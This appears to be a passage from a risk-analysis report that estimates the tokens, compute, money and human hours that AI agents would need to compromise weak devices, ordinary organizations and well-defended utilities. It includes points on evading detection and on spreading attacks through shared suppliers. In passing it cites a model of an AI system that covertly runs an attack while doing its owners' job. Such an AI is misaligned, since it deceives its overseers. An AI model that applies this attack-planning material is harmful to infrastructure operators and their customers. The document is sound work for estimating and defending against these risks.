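An attacker who wants to attack all the sites at once must also keep the earlier intrusions hidden until the last site is ready. If each site has a 1% chance of detecting the intruder each month, and the attacker stays inside each of the 20 sites for an average of six months, the chance that at least one site detects the intruder is 70%. If AI cuts the average to one month, the chance falls to 18%. For coordinated sabotage, this speed may matter more than the savings on labor.

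Attacking the sites one after another avoids that problem but gives defenders time to respond. After the Polish attack, US agencies told operators to change default passwords immediately and to require their suppliers to do the same. They also advised operators to plan for controllers that no longer work, since destroyed devices can prolong an outage.

Attacking several sites together takes fewer resources when they share equipment or a supplier. The Polish wind and solar farms used the same make of firewall, and the Unitronics controllers often had the same password. A hijacked software update spread NotPetya to many sites at once, and a hijacked update for industrial equipment could do the same. In a paper with Dragos, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists "Universal OT Malware" among the risks for 2027 and warns that greater connectivity gives attackers more ways in and helps malware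 spread.

When facilities share equipment, an attacker can gain access to each in the same way but may not be able to cause the same physical effect. Two power stations with the same controllers may run different turbines, and a command that damages the turbine at one station could trip a safety system at the other. Attacks that only switch equipment off or erase its software are easier to repeat than attacks that break machinery, but utilities can usually recover from them sooner.

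## Estimates for three kinds of large operation

This section gives rough estimates of the total resources needed for three operations, one for each meaning of "at scale": taking over 500,000 weak devices, breaking into 1,000 ordinary organizations, and disrupting five well-defended utilities. The estimates combine prices, wages and chip times from real attacks and tests. Many of the inputs are guesses, so each estimate has a low, a central and a high value.

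### From hours of work to calendar time

A simple model converts an operation's workload in human hours into the time that a group of AI agents would need:

**time = workload ÷ (number of agents × speed × share of effort)**

Speed is how fast one agent works compared with a skilled person. The share of effort is the fraction of the agents' actions that go into the attack. Researchers included it because they devised the model in 2023 for an AI system that secretly carries out an attack while doing the job its owners gave it. A criminal's agents can spend all their effort on the attack, so their share is 100%.

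One of the original worked examples underestimates how long an attack would take. In it, ten agents each work ten times as fast as a person and spend 1% of their effort on the attack, so together they do one human hour of attack work per hour. A workload of 10,000 human hours would therefore take them 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The published answer of 100 hours is correct only if the agents spend all their effort on the attack.

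| Agents | Speed | Share of effort | Time for 10,000 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 10,000 hours (14 months) |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 100 hours (4 days) |
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 2,000 hours (12 weeks) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 6 minutes |

The last row, also one of the original examples, shows the model's main weakness. It assumes that any number of agents can divide the work without ever having to wait. No attacker could study a power company, get into its network and prepare an attack on its equipment in six minutes.

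### Where the 10,000 hours come from

The usual minimum of 10,000 hours for a high-value target depends heavily on guesses about the SolarWinds campaign. The calculation starts from Microsoft's claim that at least 1,000 engineers took part, reduces that to 200 to allow for exaggeration, and assumes that each worked 40 hours a week for eight weeks, which gives 64,000 hours. No direct evidence supports either the 200 people or the eight weeks. With 20 people, the result would be 6,400 hours, and with the full 1,000 it would be 320,000.

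Another guess is that setting up about 1,000 control servers, as the Chinese unit APT1 did, takes at least 10,000 hours. That seems high, because software can largely automate the work. At one hour per server, the setup would take 1,000 hours.

Estimates of the labor behind Stuxnet vary almost as much. Ten engineers working for two to three years would have put in 40,000 to 60,000 hours. Symantec's estimate for the core developers implies 5,000 to 10,000 hours.

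As a rough check, RAND's classification of cyber operations assigns up to ten people and $1 million to an operation by a crime syndicate, and up to 100 people and $10 million to a standard operation by a capable state. Ten people work about 10,000 hours in six months. The minimum is therefore plausible for a serious criminal operation but probably low for a large state one.

### The bottleneck rule

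The share of the work that humans still do limits both how much labor AI can save and how many more targets the same staff can attack. If humans do 10% to 20% of the work, as Anthropic estimated for the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, AI can cut total human labor by at most a factor of five to ten.

The same rule limits speed when the steps have to follow one another:

**overall speedup = 1 ÷ (human share + AI share ÷ AI speedup)**

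*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) shows that a faster AI can do little to speed up an operation when humans still do part of the work. It compared AI models with experts at drawing attack graphs, which map the possible routes through a system. The experts needed 30 to 90 minutes per exercise, and the models were 60 to 245 times as fast. If AI did 80% of an operation at 60 times human speed and humans did the rest, the whole operation would be 4.7 times as fast. At 245 times human speed, it would be 4.9 times as fast. Halving the human share to 10% would raise the overall speedup to between 8.7 and 9.6 times.

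For operations in which people judge each target separately, the rule is therefore a better guide than the speed of the AI.

### Prices and chip time

All three cases use the same range of prices and chip times, which come from earlier tests and calculations:

| Per 100 million tokens | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $46 | $230 | $425 |
| H100-hours | 1 | 7 | 30 |

The low price is AISI's estimate for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and the high price is the rough figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The central price comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range, which cost $168 and, according to Zorz, used 73.1 million tokens.

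The low estimates assume that almost everything goes well for the attacker, and the high estimates assume that almost everything goes badly. Neither is likely, so the true figures probably lie well inside the range.

### 500,000 weak devices

Nobody has published how many hours went into a botnet, but Mirai had three creators. Working full time, they would have put in about 500 hours in one month or about 2,000 in four. The high value of 10,000 hours would be five people working full time for a year.

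AI would do most of its work before the botnet started to spread. The central estimate is 10 billion tokens, which would cost $23,000, slightly more than Anthropic spent on a thousand searches of the OpenBSD operating system. The low estimate covers adapting code that is already public, and the high estimate covers ten times as much searching as the central one. Servers add 1 cent per device in the low estimate, 10 cents in the central one and 30 cents in the high one, which is about what Emotet's owners spent.

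| 500,000 devices | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours before AI | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| GPU-hours | 10 | 700 | 30,000 |
| Tokens and servers | $5,500 | $73,000 | $575,000 |
| Remaining human hours (10%, 15% and 20%) | 50 | 300 | 2,000 |

A botnet of five million devices would take almost the same number of hours and tokens, because an ordinary program spreads the malware. AI makes little difference to whether such an operation is feasible, since three young men carried one out without AI in 2016.

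Costs would rise sharply if an AI agent had to attack each device individually. *Mako* (2026) describes an AI system that broke into 104 practice websites for an average of $4.61 and about 10 million tokens each. At that rate, 500,000 devices would take 5 trillion tokens, 350,000 GPU-hours and $2.3 million, which is more per device than most hijacked cameras are worth to a criminal. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports a similar range of $1 to $10 per success, with costs 2 to 2.5 times as high when agents had to search a whole domain instead of a single site.

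### 1,000 ordinary organizations

The central estimate is based on a cost of $168 per attempt, as on Zero Energy, and a success rate of one in 20. The attacker then needs 20,000 attempts for 1,000 successes, which cost $3.4 million and use about 1.5 trillion tokens. At 7 GPU-hours per attempt, slightly more than a run of 73 million tokens should need, the attempts take 140,000 GPU-hours, or about six days on a thousand chips.

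The success rate of one in 20 is an assumption, and the evidence would support quite different figures. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. Irregular reports that in its FrontierCyber tests on real products, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. In real campaigns, the political hacktivist broke into 14 of 42 targets and the Chinese espionage group into perhaps five of 30. However, people helped in both cases, and less successful attackers rarely become known.

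The low estimate combines GLM-5.2's lower price with the success rate AISI first recorded for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, three in ten attempts, though no open-weight model has yet matched that rate on the range. The high estimate assumes one success in 100 attempts at Mythos Preview's price. Both assume 100 million tokens per attempt.

| 1,000 organizations | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
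| Attempts | 3,300 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Human hours before AI | 117,000 | 328,000 | 1.4 million |
| Tokens | 330 billion | 1.5 trillion | 10 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 3,300 | 140,000 | 3 million |
| Tokens alone | $150,000 | $3.4 million | $42.5 million |
| Remaining human hours (10%, 15% and 20%) | 11,700 | 49,000 | 280,000 |

The hours of work needed before AI come from the estimates for the ransomware group Conti. The low estimate for the remaining work is about 12 hours per victim, close to the rough figures of 10 to 12 hours each for the lone extortionist and the hacktivist. The higher estimates may therefore understate what one person can do with AI agents.

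In the central case, AI would not save the attacker any money. At Conti's average wage of $11 an hour, 328,000 hours of work would cost $3.6 million. With AI, tokens would cost $3.4 million and the remaining labor about $540,000, for a total of $3.9 million. But the work would take 25 full-time staff a year instead of 164. A group that struggled to recruit, as Conti did, would gain a lot from needing fewer people, even with the same budget.

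An attacker with an equally capable open-weight model could pay much less than the $3.4 million token bill. Renting chips for 140,000 GPU-hours costs $350,000 to $560,000, a tenth to a sixth as much. Part of that difference may come from the size of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has not published its size, and the model could need far more than 7 GPU-hours per run.

Fixed costs matter little at this scale. *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* (Fussell, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which Mythos wrote Windows exploits for roughly $2,000 each. Ten such exploits would add only about $20 per victim.

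The models on Zero Energy started with access to the network. A real attacker would first need a foothold in each network, and getting it could cost more than everything else. At brokers' average price of $439, access for 20,000 attempts would cost $8.8 million. That is more than 60% of the payments to brokers that Chainalysis traced in a year, so an attacker on this scale would probably also have to find many of its own ways in.

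### Five well-defended utilities

The low estimate uses the minimum of 10,000 hours per utility, and the high estimate uses the 64,000 hours calculated for SolarWinds. The central value of 25,000 is roughly their geometric mean. Five utilities would therefore take 125,000 hours. About 40 people would need 19 months to do that much work, the same length of time that preceded the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. That attack hit three companies, and nobody has published the size of the team behind it.

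AI's share of the work is also uncertain. The estimate of 80% to 90% is based on operations that spied on office networks, and sabotage requires equipment and tests that AI cannot replace. The table is therefore based on AI doing 90%, 70% or 50% of the work.

No one has measured how many tokens an AI system would need to disrupt a utility, so the estimate converts hours of human work into tokens. On The Last Ones, a run of 100 million tokens replaces roughly 20 hours of expert work, or 5 million tokens per hour of work. The low value of 100,000 tokens per hour comes from the experiment with a model water plant, where Claude did an estimated 120 hours of work in three. This assumes that Claude used tokens about as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. The high value of 50 million tokens per hour allows for harder tasks and many failed attempts.

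| Five utilities | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours before AI | 50,000 | 125,000 | 320,000 |
| Tokens | 4.5 billion | 440 billion | 8 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 45 | 31,000 | 2.4 million |
| Tokens alone | $2,000 | $1 million | $34 million |
| Remaining human hours | 5,000 | 37,500 | 160,000 |

The low estimate of $2,000 mainly shows that tokens could be a negligible part of the cost of attacking five utilities. It is not a realistic budget for the attack. None of these figures include test equipment, spies or relay servers.

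AI saves more money here than it does with the 1,000 organizations, because skilled engineers cost more than Conti's staff. At $45 an hour, the rate that *Cybersecurity AI* uses for an expert, the labor would cost $5.6 million without AI. With AI, the remaining labor and the tokens would cost about $2.7 million.

These estimates assume that AI can do its share of the work, but the most relevant test covers only the planning. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models produced complete plans in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

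An attacker who can check plans cheaply can make up for a lower success rate with a few more attempts. A model that succeeds 36.2% of the time needs about three attempts per working plan, compared with slightly more than one at 90%. But checking a plan against real equipment is expensive, and Frenos did not test whether the models could carry out their plans. It also withheld the models' names, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the test.

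### Objections to the estimates

**Hours of human work do not convert into tokens at a single rate.** AI's advantage over people varies widely from task to task. Alias Robotics, a company that sells AI security tools, says that on the forensic part of a cyber defense exercise, its model did in 12 hours what a team of experts had needed more than 48 hours to do. That is about four times as fast, compared with 60 to 245 times for drawing attack graphs. This mainly affects the estimate for the utilities, since the estimate for 1,000 organizations uses the measured cost of whole attempts.

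**AI can hardly speed up some steps.** *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* points out that network scans are already automated, that phishing depends on when people read their messages, and that data moves only as fast as the network allows. If an operation has 10,000 hours of work and 30 days of unavoidable waiting, 100 agents working at human speed would need about 34 days, and 1,000 agents would still need more than 30.

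Waiting increases the calendar time but not necessarily the number of tokens. It matters most for the utilities, where a saboteur may have to stay hidden until the right moment.

**Simulated networks lack defenders.** Zero Energy had no security team. Zorz reports that its builders also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. Alias Robotics reports that when it added AI defenders to its own simulated networks, attackers' success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 55%. 1,000 successes would cost about $305,000 in tokens at a 55% success rate and would be impossible at 0%.

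Layers of defense can raise the attacker's costs very quickly. In the mathematical model of *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, an attempt succeeds only if every defense fails. If each defense fails independently with probability p, the chance of getting past n of them is:

**chance of success = p^n**

Five independent defenses that each fail 55% of the time would give the success rate of one in 20. A sixth would raise the token cost of 1,000 successes from $3.4 million to $6.1 million, and ten would raise it to $66 million. Real defenses are not fully independent, however, because one stolen administrator's password may get an attacker past several at once.

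**Failed attempts can alert defenders.** In the central case, 19,000 attempts fail. If one failure in 100 led the target to publish a useful warning, the first warning would come after 100 failures on average, when the attacker had broken into only about five organizations. If that warning halved the success rate from then on, the total token cost would nearly double, to $6.7 million.

Attackers can also learn from their failures, which would raise their success rate. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* considers attackers who need an average of 20 attempts to break each of 15 defenses but can get past a defense every time once they have broken it. If defenders have a 5% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is less than 5%. Doubling the chance of catching each attempt would reduce that chance to about one in 100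 million.

The paper assumes that defenders remove an attacker and repair every broken defense as soon as they detect anything, which many companies could not do. Still, it shows why an estimate based on repeated attempts that each take few resources does not automatically apply to a well-monitored utility.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

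| Operation | Input | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 devices | Use of AI | Before release only, or on every device | $73,000 to $2.4 million |
| 500,000 devices | Tokens used before release | 1 to 100 billion | $52,000 to $280,000 |
| 1,000 organizations | Success rate | 3 in 10 to 1 in 100 | $560,000 to $16.8 million |
| 1,000 organizations | Price per attempt | $46 to $425 | $920,000 to $8.5 million |
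| 1,000 organizations | Hours per victim before AI | 117 to 1,404 | 18,000 to 211,000 remaining human hours |
| 1,000 organizations | Human share of the work | 10% to 20% | 33,000 to 66,000 remaining human hours |
| Five utilities | Tokens per human hour | 100,000 to 50 million | $20,000 to $10 million |
| Five utilities | Hours before AI | 50,000 to 320,000 | 15,000 to 96,000 remaining human hours |
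| Five utilities | Human share of the work | 10% to 50% | 12,500 to 62,500 remaining human hours |

For the attack on utilities, tokens per hour changes the cost 500-fold, more than any other input in the table. But a state could afford even the highest figure, so the original workload and the human share probably matter more to whether the attack happens.

For the 1,000 organizations, the success rate has the largest effect on cost. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success. This does not necessarily conflict with the cost estimate, because the paper estimates yearly damage instead of the attacker's costs.

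A small disagreement about the probability of success can mean a large disagreement about cost. An expert who puts the success rate at 1% expects the attacker to pay five times as much per success as an expert who puts it at 5%.

Tests against active defenders would therefore narrow the estimate for ordinary organizations more than better figures for token prices or chip speeds would. Sperisen and colleagues have called for such tests, partly because AI models may soon solve nearly all the cyber ranges without active defenders.
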